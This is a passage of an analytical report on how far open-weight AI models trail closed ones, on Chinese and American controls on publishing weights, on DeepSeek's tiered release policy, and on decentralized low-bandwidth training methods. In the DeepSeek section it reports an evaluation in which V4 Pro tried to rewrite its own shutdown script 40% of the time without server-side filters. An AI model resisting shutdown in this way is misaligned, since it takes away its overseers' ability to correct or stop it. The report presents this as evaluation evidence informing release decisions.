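These estimates start the clock when outsiders can first test a closed model, but its developer has had it for longer. If the developer finished training it on an earlier date T₀, then the public gets an equivalent model after

D − T₀ = (D − T) + (T − T₀)

The delay between finishing training and releasing a model can be long. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They also estimate that if Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, it waited 114 days before releasing Claude Fable 5. With a 114-day delay, a measured lag of three months means a company had the capability almost seven months before everyone else.

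Limited releases make it harder to choose a starting date for measuring the lag. Selected organisations had Mythos Preview in April, while the general public got Fable 5 in June. Measuring from April gives a lag about two months longer than measuring from June.

Open-weight developers also test their models before release, so a comparison of skill would have to subtract their own delay. Using the full private delay would exaggerate the difference between the two groups. Cloutier and colleagues consider whether longer safety testing at the leading labs makes the followers look faster than they are. They answer that long delays are nothing new, since GPT-4's was longer than Fable's. That is a fair defence of their trend, but it doesn't shorten the lag. The full delay is the relevant measure for a stateless future, because during that time only the developer, and any government that can direct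 it, has the model.

Estimates of the lag leave out models that are never released, because they have no release date. Epoch AI notes that the leading labs may hold models back for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. The labs' private lead could grow a great deal while the published estimates stay at four months.

### Whether followers could keep pace alone

All the measured lags come from a period in which followers had leaders to learn from, and following takes much less compute than leading. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, though it marks that figure as speculative. Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a little under a tenth as much, to train Kimi K2.5, which came out less than six months later and scored 148 on the index, against GPT-5's 150.

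Some of the saving came from general improvements in training methods, which help everyone. Followers also save by not repeating the leaders' failed experiments, since they can see from a successful product which approach is worth copying. Distillation saves more, because the leader has already paid for the research that made its model's answers good.

The US government accuses Moonshot of relying on both distillation and American chips. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, wrote that the company had distilled Anthropic's Fable to build K3. He also wrote that it had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the United States bars from sale to Chinese firms, and had used others in Thailand. He said only that Moonshot had "likely" used the chips for training. *White House* (Stan, 2026) reports the accusation and the response of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen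 Huang, who said the answer was to embrace Chinese AI, not ban it. Huang's response is about policy and does not settle whether Moonshot had the chips, and Nvidia would gain from looser export rules.

If the 114-day estimate is right, Fable 5 came out around 9 June, about five weeks before Moonshot announced K3. Unless Moonshot had access earlier, that was too late for most of K3's pre-training, so copying from Fable could have affected mainly the final stages of training. Moonshot could have started distilling from older Claude or GPT models much sooner.

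Moonshot has also done work that it could not have copied from a chatbot's answers. The Kimi team reports that changes to K3's design and training made it about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2 at turning compute into capability. It also reports that an early version of K3 did most of the team's work to speed up the low-level code that runs on the chips. These are the company's own claims, but it published the design and weights, so others can check much of this. K3's high score on the private office tasks also suggests it can do more than repeat another model's answers to well-known tests.

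Chips may be the tighter limit. Huawei said its Ascend chips could run K3 on the day the weights came out, which helps with inference but doesn't show that Moonshot could have trained the model on them. Three days after announcing K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions because it was short of compute, according to a headline Yicai carried. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that about 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. A Chinese developer that couldn't use American chips at home or rent them abroad would have to compete for a much smaller supply.

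Followers without American models or chips would probably keep improving, since they already have skilled researchers, published methods and strong open models. They can also distil from one another's open models, though Meta's licence leaves it unclear whether people may use Muse Spark Open's outputs for this. But they can't learn the leaders' latest discoveries from open models that are behind the frontier. They would have to make more of those discoveries themselves, with less compute for experiments, so the lag would probably grow.

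Mythos Preview gives a rough idea of what withholding a model achieves. Few outsiders could use it, so Zhipu had little opportunity to distil it, yet GLM-5.3 came close to it in cybersecurity within about five months. This suggests the leaders gain months, not years, by restricting a single model. It is weaker evidence about the effect of restricting all their models, because OpenAI was selling GPT-5.5, which scored almost as high on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, from April.

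## Whether governments can stop the release of weights

China or the United States could have forbidden every release of a near-frontier model so far, because the companies responsible are all Chinese (Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba) or American (Meta, Amazon and Reflection). But a ban cannot recall weights that are already public, so if both governments imposed one tomorrow, everyone would still have Kimi K3.1 Pro. That model is three months behind closed models, and within a year it would be about fifteen months behind if closed models kept improving and outsiders did not improve it. Frontier AI without a leading state therefore depends on new releases, which both governments have reasons to allow and reasons to stop.

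### Openness and control in China

On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot announced K3, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source and openness. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks that observers who took this as a promise that Chinese companies would go on publishing weights read too much into one line. The second of Xi's four points called for awareness of risk and for "security and controllability". His words about open source also date back to a 2017 Chinese government plan, written before large language models existed. China's rules on generative AI commit the state to giving development and security equal emphasis, and Webster concludes that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance them for open weights. Also in July, news reports described official talks about limiting overseas access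 to China's best models.

The Chinese government gains much from openness. DeepSeek's first widely noticed model, in January 2025, showed that China was closer to the frontier than most people had thought. Programmers around the world now build on Chinese models, and some of them may later buy Chinese cloud services. Start-ups that publish good models attract investors and staff more easily. They also have too few chips to serve every customer while training the next model, and publishing lets other companies serve some of those customers. Cheap open models also put pressure on American companies' prices, which the Chinese government may welcome while the American government restricts its access to chips.

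People often suggest that the Chinese government might change its mind about open models because dissidents could use them to organise against the Communist Party. Webster doubts it, because anyone trying to reach many people online in China has to pass several identity checks, and running the most capable models at full capacity can take millions of dollars of hardware. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are more likely to change its mind. Chinese models were still well behind in cyber capabilities when he wrote in August, but GLM-5.3 has since narrowed the gap.

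Webster also infers that officials did not see the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk, since they could have stopped it. This inference is reasonable if somebody in government assessed each model beforehand, but otherwise the releases are weaker evidence of what Beijing would tolerate.

### The October export proposal

On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft list of technologies whose export they would ban or restrict. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports 14 additions to the banned category and 26 to the restricted category, whose technologies companies can still export if they follow the rules. Of these 40 additions, 23 concern AI. The draft would ban the export of core technology from large models trained on the state's key sensitive data, and from AI agents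 that serve defence, core government work or critical information systems. According to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026), it would also ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict technology for discovering software vulnerabilities. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) reports that the draft also targets the best general-purpose models.

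Whether the rules would restrict open weights depends largely on what counts as an export. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the proposal covers the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology but exempts access through an *API*, a connection that lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the developer's servers. A Chinese company could therefore sell foreigners access to a model but might need permission to give them the model itself. Publishing the weights gives them the model, so the draft would probably cover publication too.

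Export licensing is poorly suited to published weights, though, because it works best when there is a known buyer and a contract to inspect. A company that publishes weights has neither, and it could upload the file to a Chinese website that foreigners can also reach. It is also hard to say when a general-purpose model "contains" a restricted technology. GLM-5.3, for example, is good at finding vulnerabilities but was not built solely for that purpose. It will remain uncertain whether the controls cover published weights unless the ministries name public downloads in the final text.

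The list was still a draft at the end of October, but companies had already been required to register some transfers in advance since 16 October, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026). Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro after that date, so either the requirement did not apply to the model or Moonshot met it.

Beijing's motives can also be read in more than one way. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes the revision as routine and not directed at any country. According to PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026), the draft appeared as China and the United States were making progress on a system for notifying each other of dangerous AI incidents. Controls on the spread of hacking tools would suit both governments in those talks,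 while controls on the best general models would mainly protect China's commercial and military position.

### How DeepSeek proposes to decide

DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its release rules on 3 December. The next day the document was gone from its website, according to the Chinese news site 观察者网 (*DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源*, 2026). The reason is unclear, and DeepSeek may still change the rules, but they remain the most detailed account of how a leading open-weight developer might decide to keep a model closed.

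DeepSeek has reaffirmed that it will keep publishing weights, but it treats hosting a model and publishing it as separate decisions. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), a model approved for DeepSeek's website and API does not automatically qualify for download, because the company runs extra safety filters on its own servers that do not come with the downloaded weights.

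The filters can make a large difference to how a model behaves. DeepSeek asked Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, to evaluate a version of its V4 Pro model, and Concordia published the results on 25 November. In one test, the model tried to rewrite its shutdown script 40% of the time without the filters, which is how a private copy would run, and 12% of the time with them.

DeepSeek therefore plans to turn the filters off when it tests any model it may publish. The tests cover four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of control. Loss of control means that humans can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model (赵, 2026, *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛*). The testers ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough. The second question matters because a model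 that can deceive people may not tend to, a distinction that 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, draws from the policy.

The company then puts the model in one of three tiers for each kind of risk. It compares the model with the strongest one that anyone can download, and with the leading models available only through a developer's service. The conditions for publishing appear in most detail in 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*:

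| Tier | The model's ability in one area of risk | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open-weight model | Ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the best open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Extra risk analysis, safeguards that preferably still work after release, tests without filters, consideration of a staged release, and approval by an ethics committee |
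| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | No release unless the extra analysis finds a documented margin of safety; the committee must also approve |

The extra analysis checks the model against "red lines", levels of risk it must not reach. DeepSeek takes them from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which covers where people would use the model, who might cause harm with it and what it would enable them to do. If the remaining risk is too high, the company can pause the release, release a different version instead or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026).

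Epoch AI's cybersecurity scores from October illustrate the tiers, although DeepSeek would use its own tests and judgement. The best open model, GLM-5.3, scored 160, and the leading closed models scored 171. A new DeepSeek model that scored 155 would be in L1, one that scored 165 in L2 and one that scored 172 in L3. A model in L1 for manipulation but L3 for cyberattacks would still face the strictest conditions.

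The tiers are relative, so other companies can move them. If Moonshot published a model with 168 points, DeepSeek's 165-point model would drop from L2 to L1 and no longer need the committee's approval, though it would be just as dangerous. This is partly reasonable, because a weaker model adds little danger once people can download a stronger one. DeepSeek says it will estimate the risk each release adds and also the cumulative risk, and the cumulative estimate might catch a series of releases that each look minor. But under the tiers themselves, the least cautious developer has the most influence over everyone else's threshold.

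DeepSeek's policy is strictest about the kind of release that would create a stateless frontier. An open-weight model that matched the best closed models in cyberattacks or biology would fall in L3, and DeepSeek would by default keep it closed. If every open-weight developer followed this rule, the lag between open and closed models would tend to persist in the four risk areas, even if those developers became able to catch up. The lag could still disappear in other areas, such as office work. The comparison covers only closed models that customers can already use, so a lab's unreleased models would not raise the threshold for L3.

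The default leaves DeepSeek a lot of discretion. DeepSeek sets no numerical limit for an acceptable margin of safety. It promises to summarise the test results and its reasons for publishing in a statement with each release, but does not promise to publish the full analysis. The ethics committee has at least seven members, all from the company's management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and outside experts are invited when needed. DeepSeek separates the people who test a model from those who manage its release, which should help, but the committee still answers to a company that benefits from publishing.

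Other Chinese companies are considering a middle course. Alibaba and Tencent recently announced that they would reduce the ability of their advanced models to carry out cyberattacks, according to 观察者网. Their open models would then be close to the frontier at most tasks but deliberately worse at hacking. How long they stayed worse at it would depend on how easily others could restore the ability with further training.

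### Promotion and restriction in the United States

The American government also wants American open-weight models to spread. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration argued that open models have strategic value because businesses and researchers around the world could adopt them as standards. It left developers to decide whether to publish their models and proposed giving academics and start-ups better access to compute. Lambert, whose rankings track how American and Chinese open models compare, launched the ATOM Project (American Truly Open Models) the following month. It campaigns for American laboratories with enough chips to build open models as good as China's. The releases from Meta and Reflection in October, and from Amazon in December, partly delivered what the administration and Lambert had asked for.

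The US government has so far been reluctant to restrict the publication of American weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued export controls on the weights of the largest models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The controls exempted models whose weights were public, and the Trump administration announced in May that it would withdraw the whole rule. American export law generally does not cover published information, and a developer might also argue in court that publishing weights is a form of speech. But the government can influence companies in other ways. Anthropic withdrew earlier Fable and Mythos models after government directives, and an administration worried about cyberattacks could put similar pressure on a company that was about to publish.

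American orders cannot stop Chinese developers such as Moonshot from publishing weights. In July 2026, while the White House was accusing Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable, policymakers and commentators debated measures that would amount to a de facto ban on Chinese models. These included blacklisting their developers, excluding the models from government purchases and making hosting companies liable for harm.

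In January 2025 the Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List, which restricts what American companies can export to it. Zhipu later released GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and Americans could download both. The listing may have slowed Zhipu's work by making chips harder to get, but it did not cover downloads of Zhipu's models. To block the models themselves, the government would have to forbid Americans to use or host them.

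Purchasing rules reach only some users. In early 2025 Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea blocked DeepSeek's app or banned it from government devices, and NASA and the US Navy told staff not to use DeepSeek, according to CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*. Officials were worried about how the app handled data. That concern largely disappears when an agency runs the weights on its own machines, because it doesn't need to send any data to DeepSeek. A ban on running Chinese weights would need another justification, such as hidden flaws or political bias in the model. Purchasing rules could have a wide effect if they applied to contractors, since a software company might drop Chinese models from its products altogether to keep its government customers.

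Liability would put pressure on American hosts such as Baseten and Fireworks, which might well stop offering a model they neither trained nor fully understand if they could lose a lawsuit over it. Most customers cannot run Kimi K3 themselves, so they would then have to rent it from a host abroad. American companies that use K3 in their products, such as Cursor and Cognition, might have to pay more for a closed model or accept a weaker open one.

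A plan from November 2026 would make companies disclose their use of Chinese models. The July debate had evidently not led to a general ban, since disclosure makes sense only if companies may still use the models. Customers and officials would learn how much American software depends on Chinese weights, which is hard to know now because a company can adapt a model and sell the result under its own name. Some companies might switch to avoid public embarrassment. The plan would do little about private users or about criminals who don't intend to comply.

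### Who each control can reach

| Control | Developer | Host | Someone running a private copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order not to publish, or an export licence that covers weights | Yes, before release and within the state's territory | Only by cutting off new models | No, for models already published |
| DeepSeek's release policy | Yes, but only DeepSeek | No | No |
| Safety rules for AI services | Where the developer also runs a service | Yes, within the state's territory | No |
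| Liability for hosts | Not if it is abroad and only publishes weights | Yes, within the state's territory | No |
| Purchasing rules | Through lost sales | Through lost sales | Government staff and possibly contractors |
| Disclosure rules | Not if it is abroad | If the rules cover hosts | Companies that comply |
| Licence conditions | No, since the developer sets them | Yes, where a court can enforce them | Mostly businesses with something to lose |

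China already regulates hosts at home. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard in force since November 2025, applies to companies that offer AI services. Georgetown University's CSET, which translated it, doubts how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts while companies compete hard and replace their models quickly. Even perfect enforcement would not affect a host running the same Chinese weights in another country.

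Licences can bind users in other countries, but they are better at collecting money than at preventing harm. Moonshot can expect a large hosting company to sign the agreement required for Kimi K3, because a lawsuit could threaten the company's customers and assets. DeepSeek has released its weights mainly under the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and sell the material for any purpose as long as they keep the copyright notice. DeepSeek's December policy also mentions licence and acceptable-use terms that cover the four kinds of risk. The MIT licence contains no such terms, so DeepSeek would have to add some or choose another licence. The new terms would bind only people who receive the model under them, and a group planning a biological attack would ignore them.

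None of these controls works against someone who already has the weights, owns or secretly rents the hardware, and lives where no government that wants to stop them can act. The cost of hardware keeps this group small for the largest models, but the group grows as smaller models catch up with larger ones.

An order not to publish is the strongest control, but each government would lose something by acting first. If Beijing stopped its companies, developers abroad would move to American open models, and China would give up the influence that Webster describes. If Washington stopped Meta and Amazon, it would leave the market to Chinese models, which the Action Plan was meant to prevent. The two governments could avoid these losses by acting together, and a shared fear of cyberattacks might persuade them to. They would also need the cooperation of any other country whose companies were near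 the frontier. These governments could then close this route to a stateless frontier, unless people without a company's backing could train a frontier model themselves.

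## How one model is trained across slow internet links

People without a large data centre can pool smaller machines that they own or rent. But machines that train one model together must keep its weights in sync, and ordinary internet connections are far too slow for the usual method. Since 2023, researchers have found several ways to train with much less communication, and participants in one recent run used some of them to train a model with 72 billion weights.

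### Why ordinary training needs fast links

Developers usually divide training by *data parallelism*. Every machine holds a copy of the model and reads a different part of each batch of text. It then computes a *gradient*, a list of numbers that show how each weight should change so that the model predicts that text better. The machines average their gradients and all make the same update, so their copies stay identical.

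The machines exchange gradients at every update, and a gradient has as many numbers as the model has weights. Links inside a data centre are fast enough for this. *Decentralized Training Looms* (Long, 2024), an essay for the start-up Pluralis Research, puts their speed at about 500 gigabits per second, compared with about 200 megabits per second (Mbps) between machines on the internet.

Epoch AI worked out how long DeepSeek v3 would take to train in this way over home connections, which typically upload at about 60 Mbps. Each of the 671 billion numbers in its gradient takes up 32 bits. A machine has to both send and receive that much data, which doubles the total:

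2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 Mbps ≈ 8 days per update

The exchanges alone would take about 5,000 years over the model's roughly 235,000 updates. Adding machines would not shorten this, because each one has to exchange the whole gradient however small its share of the batch. Faster connections would cut the time in proportion to their speed, but even at 200 Mbps the run would take well over a thousand years. With ten minutes for each exchange at 60 Mbps, the machines could train a model with at most about 600 million weights.

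### Exchanging less often

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, let the machines work alone for longer. Their method, from Google DeepMind, repeats a round of four steps:

1. Every participant starts with the same shared weights, θ.
2. Each participant trains its copy for H ordinary steps on its own share of the data and ends up with slightly different weights, θᵢ.
3. Each participant calculates its total change, Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ, and the participants average these changes.
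4. They use the average to update θ, and the next round begins.

In the last step, the participants treat the average change as one large gradient and add *momentum*, which carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds. If several rounds in a row push a weight in the same direction, that weight moves further. This step produces a much better model than averaging everyone's weights.

With H set to 500, participants communicate 500 times less often than in ordinary training. Douillard and colleagues tested this on models with up to 400 million weights and measured *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts text better. With eight participants, a model with 150 million weights reached 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary training with the same compute and number of steps. Ordinary training reached a better 14.72 when it spread the same compute over eight times as many updates,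 but this took eight times as long. Perplexity was only 2.9% higher with 1,000 steps between exchanges than with 50, so the exact value of H mattered little.

Exchanging data only once every 500 updates would cut Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek v3 from 5,000 years to about ten. That is still too long, but the method already worked for smaller models. Prime Intellect first used it on a model with just over a billion weights and then on the much larger INTELLECT-1.

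For INTELLECT-1, participants exchanged their changes to the model every 100 steps and rounded each number to 8 bits, a technique known as *quantization*. Up to 14 participants trained at once, each with eight H100s. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that they trained for about 38 minutes between exchanges and that each exchange took 8.3 minutes. Epoch AI puts the exchange at seven minutes. Using the 8.3-minute figure, the chips were training about 82% of the time.

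### Sending only the largest changes

DiLoCo participants communicate rarely, but each message still contains a number for every weight. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, shortened the messages with a method they call SparseLoCo. Each participant sends only its largest changes and saves the rest for later. It keeps the unsent amounts in a list, e, with one entry per weight. After H local steps, a participant has a total change Δ, as in DiLoCo, and then does the following:

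1. **e ← 0.95 × e + Δ.** It shrinks the amounts left over from earlier rounds by 5% and adds the new changes.
2. **s = Q(Top-k(e)).** It picks the k largest entries, whether positive or negative, and rounds each to one of four values, so that a value takes up only 2 bits. This is the message.
3. **e ← e − s.** It subtracts what it is sending, and whatever remains waits for a later round.
4. **θ ← θ − α × (average of everyone's s).** All participants download the messages, average them and move the shared weights by that average times a step size, α.

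Suppose a weight changes by 0.3 every round and participants send only saved amounts above 1. The saved amount grows from 0.3 to about 0.59, 0.86 and then 1.11, so the participant sends it in the fourth round. A small but steady change therefore arrives late, while small changes that keep reversing direction mostly cancel out before anyone sends them.

Sarfi and colleagues found that simply adding this kind of selection to DiLoCo made the model much worse. SparseLoCo works because it drops DiLoCo's shared momentum and relies on the saved list, which also carries earlier movement forward. To check this explanation, they trained DiLoCo without momentum, and its prediction error rose from 2.760 to 2.868. They then gave each participant its own momentum and deleted the largest entries from it after every round, much as SparseLoCo does, which brought the error back down to 2.761.

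The comparison used a model with 512 million weights and eight participants. Ordinary training had an error of 2.69, DiLoCo 2.76, and SparseLoCo 2.70 when it sent about 3% of the changes. SparseLoCo cut the size of a message from about 1 gigabyte in ordinary training to 17 megabytes and the number of exchanges from 2,445 to 163, so each participant sent nearly 900 times less data in total. But when participants sent less than 1% of the changes, the error rose to 2.79, worse than DiLoCo's.

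### Training while messages travel

In the basic versions of both methods, participants stop training while they wait for one another's messages. DiLoCo also sends everything at once, so it needs a fast connection for a few minutes and then none for much longer. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025), by a Google team, introduced a version that deals with both problems. Participants divide the weights into fragments and exchange one fragment at a time, at different steps. They keep training during each exchange and insert the averaged fragment when it arrives a few steps later. By then it is slightly out of date, but a short delay does little harm to the model. If participants also round each number they send to 4 bits, they need about 100 times less bandwidth than in ordinary data parallelism, according to Epoch AI.

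In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that INTELLECT-1 could have been eight times larger using the same connections. Sending only a quarter of the changes, in 4-bit numbers, would have made each message eight times smaller. Developers usually increase training data in proportion to model size, so by the formula C = 6 × N × D, a model eight times larger would take 64 times as much compute. Streaming might allow the model to double in size again.

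### Splitting the model between machines

All these methods require each participant to hold the whole model, and training needs far more memory than inference. The usual training procedure stores four numbers per weight: the weight itself, its gradient and two running averages of past gradients. At four bytes each, a model with 72 billion weights needs about 1.15 terabytes. Long cites Apple's M3 Max, a laptop chip, as an example of capable consumer hardware, but it can use only 128 gigabytes, about a ninth of that.

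Participants with less memory can each hold part of one model. In *pipeline parallelism*, each machine holds a few of the model's layers, runs them, and passes its intermediate results to the machine with the next layers. The gradients later travel back through the same machines. Long notes that the weights of one layer of Meta's 70-billion-weight Llama 3 take up about 2 gigabytes, which a home graphics chip can hold.

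In 2023, Ryabinin and colleagues designed SWARM, a version for unreliable machines connected over the internet. Several machines hold copies of the same layers, so a machine can pass its work to whichever is available, and the run continues if one leaves. According to Long, researchers used such methods to train models with 1.3 billion weights over 200 Mbps links in about twice the usual time.

Pipeline parallelism works better for larger models. Doubling the width of a model's layers doubles the amount of numbers a machine sends for each token but roughly quadruples the computation it does. The machine therefore spends a smaller share of its time waiting for the network.

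Pluralis reduced the traffic further with a method it calls Protocol Models, which forces the intermediate results into a simpler form that takes up to 100 times fewer numbers to represent. Pluralis trained a model with 8 billion weights this way and another with 7.5 billion on a network of volunteers.

Researchers can also combine the two approaches. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026) describes runs in which some participants hold a complete copy of the model and others form groups that each share one. The participants exchange changes to the model using SparseLoCo, and the groups compress the data they pass between layers. Compression reduced the model's quality only slightly, and the loss was smaller when only the groups that needed compression used it. The models had at most a billion weights, so it is still unclear how well this would work on a large model.

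A more radical idea is to train blocks of layers separately. In ordinary training, the first layers can't be updated until the gradient has travelled back through all the later ones. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) instead gives each block its own task of recovering the correct text from a version with added noise. A machine training one block then needs only a few gigabytes of graphics memory and never waits for the other blocks.

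Toth and Oprisa's model had an error of 1.359 on a small text collection, close to the 1.32 of a model trained in the ordinary way. They also simulated unreliable machines, and quality held up when 86% of updates arrived on time but fell sharply below about 60%. They work for a company developing the method, and their tests are too small to show that it would suit a frontier model.

Splitting a model also affects who can publish it. With DiLoCo or SparseLoCo, every participant has a complete copy after each round, so any of them could upload it. When the model is split, each participant has only a part, and whoever collects the parts decides whether to publish the full model.

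### Generating answers on scattered machines

Scattered machines can do much of the work of reinforcement learning, as they did for INTELLECT-2. Each needs a recent copy of the model to generate attempts, but it sends back only text, a few kilobytes per thousand tokens. A smaller group of machines then uses the attempts and their scores to update the weights.

The updated weights still have to reach the machines that generate the attempts. INTELLECT-2 has 32 billion weights, which take up 64 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so one copy takes about 17 minutes to download over a 500 Mbps connection. In *asynchronous* reinforcement learning, the machines keep generating attempts with an older version of the model, often two to five updates behind, while the new one downloads.

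Prime Intellect also threw out groups of attempts that all received the same score. The method compares better attempts with worse ones, so the model can't learn anything from such a group. Discarding these groups meant generating more attempts for each update, which suited a network with many scattered machines. The machines that generated attempts did four times as much computation as those that updated the weights.

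Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3, the larger successor to this model, at a single site. Epoch AI thinks the success of INTELLECT-3 prepares the way for larger decentralized runs. It may, but the choice of a single site also suggests that Prime Intellect found centralized training more convenient once it could get enough chips in one place.

### Covenant-72B

Covenant AI used SparseLoCo in a much larger test, pre-training a model with 72 billion weights from scratch on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone with suitable hardware could join. An automatic scoring system chose which updates to use, and participants received payment through a cryptocurrency network.

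In each round, a participant trained for about 20 minutes, or 30 local steps. It then divided its changes into blocks of 4,096 values and sent the 64 largest from each block. Each value took up 2 bits, plus 12 bits for its position in the block, since 12 bits are enough to number 4,096 places. The message was therefore smaller than a full set of 32-bit changes by a factor of

(4,096 × 32) ÷ (64 × 14) ≈ 146

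For 72 billion weights, that comes to about 2 gigabytes per round, which takes under three minutes to upload at 100 Mbps. In ordinary training, each participant would have sent 288 gigabytes after every step, or 8.6 terabytes over the same 30 steps. With Covenant's settings, Epoch AI's figure of 5,000 years for DeepSeek v3 would fall to a little over a year.

Downloads take longer than uploads because each participant needs everyone else's message. With 20 participants, that is nearly 40 gigabytes per round, or about ten minutes at 500 Mbps. Yet Lidin and colleagues report that communication took an average of 70 seconds per round, with each participant limited to 500 Mbps down and 110 Mbps up. At those speeds even the upload should take over two minutes, and the main text of their report does not explain the discrepancy. They calculate that the chips were training 94.5% of the time. If participants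 had transferred everything at the stated speeds and stopped training while they waited, the figure would have been closer to 60%. That would have slowed the run without changing the quality of the model.

The participants uploaded their messages to storage run by Cloudflare, an American company, and downloaded one another's messages from there instead of exchanging them directly. This made it easier for participants to join and leave, but Cloudflare could have interrupted the run by closing their accounts. The participants could probably have moved to another storage company, since the method only needs a place to put files.

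On average, about 24 participants submitted updates in each round, and the system used updates from about 17 of them, with a maximum of 20. At least 70 different participants contributed over the run. Covenant AI had to adjust its training schedule when fewer people took part than it had planned. Late in the run, the model stopped improving, and the team got it improving again by reducing the step size α from 1 to 0.65.

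Lidin and colleagues compared the finished model with two earlier decentralized models and two from ordinary clusters. One of the decentralized models was Consilience, from Nous Research. Its participants exchange their largest changes after every step, so they need faster connections. iroh's *Use Case*, a page by the company that supplies the networking software, puts the requirement at 1 gigabit per second, down from 10. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on seven tests of knowledge and common sense:

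| | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience | Covenant-72B | LLM360 K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where trained | Internet | Internet | Internet | One cluster | One cluster |
| Weights | 10 billion | 40 billion | 72 billion | 65 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 1 trillion | 1.2 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| ARC-Challenge | 44.8 | 31.1 | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 71.8 | 55.8 | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
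| PIQA | 77.4 | 76.1 | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 43.8 | 35.2 | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
| HellaSwag | 70.3 | 63.7 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande | 63.3 | 57.0 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
| MMLU | 32.7 | 24.2 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |

Covenant-72B beat both earlier decentralized models on all seven tests. It beat K2 on three of them and LLaMA-2-70B on two, and was trained on fewer tokens than either. Meta released LLaMA-2 in 2023 and K2 dates from 2024, so Covenant-72B roughly matched what a well-equipped company could do about three years earlier. After further training as a chatbot, it solved 26% of the problems on a competition mathematics test, against 19% for K2's chatbot, but 64% of school-level word problems, against 79% for K2's.

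The comparison also can't show how much the slow connections reduced quality, because the models were trained on different data. Lidin and colleagues think differences in data explain most of the gaps. To find out, someone would have to train the same 72-billion-weight model on the same data in one cluster. Sarfi and colleagues made this comparison with much smaller models and found almost no loss of quality.

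Consilience, a model from a large decentralized run, used almost five times as much training compute as INTELLECT-1 but did worse on every test. Its MMLU score is about the 25% a model would get by guessing among four possible answers. Lidin and colleagues tested the version from Nous's first run, and its poor results may be due to the data or other choices rather than the way participants communicated.

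Covenant-72B also supports part of Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch expected better compression to allow a model eight times larger than INTELLECT-1, and Covenant-72B was 7.2 times larger. But it was trained on only slightly more text, so the run took about eight times as much compute, not the 64 times that proportionally more text would have required. Participants could send the updates for a much larger model, but they did not contribute enough chips to train it on that much text.

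### What participants give up

Participants in a DiLoCo run train alone between exchanges, so their copies drift apart, and averaging gets less out of the same compute as the number of copies grows. Epoch AI estimates the loss from results in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), by Charles and colleagues. Going from one participant to eight does as much harm as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If each further eightfold increase costs another factor of 1.5, a run with n participants needs

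1.5^(log₈ n)

times as much compute as a single cluster. That comes to about 1.8 for 20 participants and six for 10,000. The second figure is a long extrapolation, and Epoch AI calls it naive. The formula also describes DiLoCo, and SparseLoCo may lose more or less.

Douillard and colleagues' models improved as they added participants, which seems to show the opposite, but each new participant also brought its own compute and data. Going from one participant to eight lowered perplexity from 16.23 to 15.02, while going from eight to 64, with eight times as much compute, lowered it only to 14.96. The model was very small and may have had little left to learn, but the result fits the idea that each extra copy helps less.

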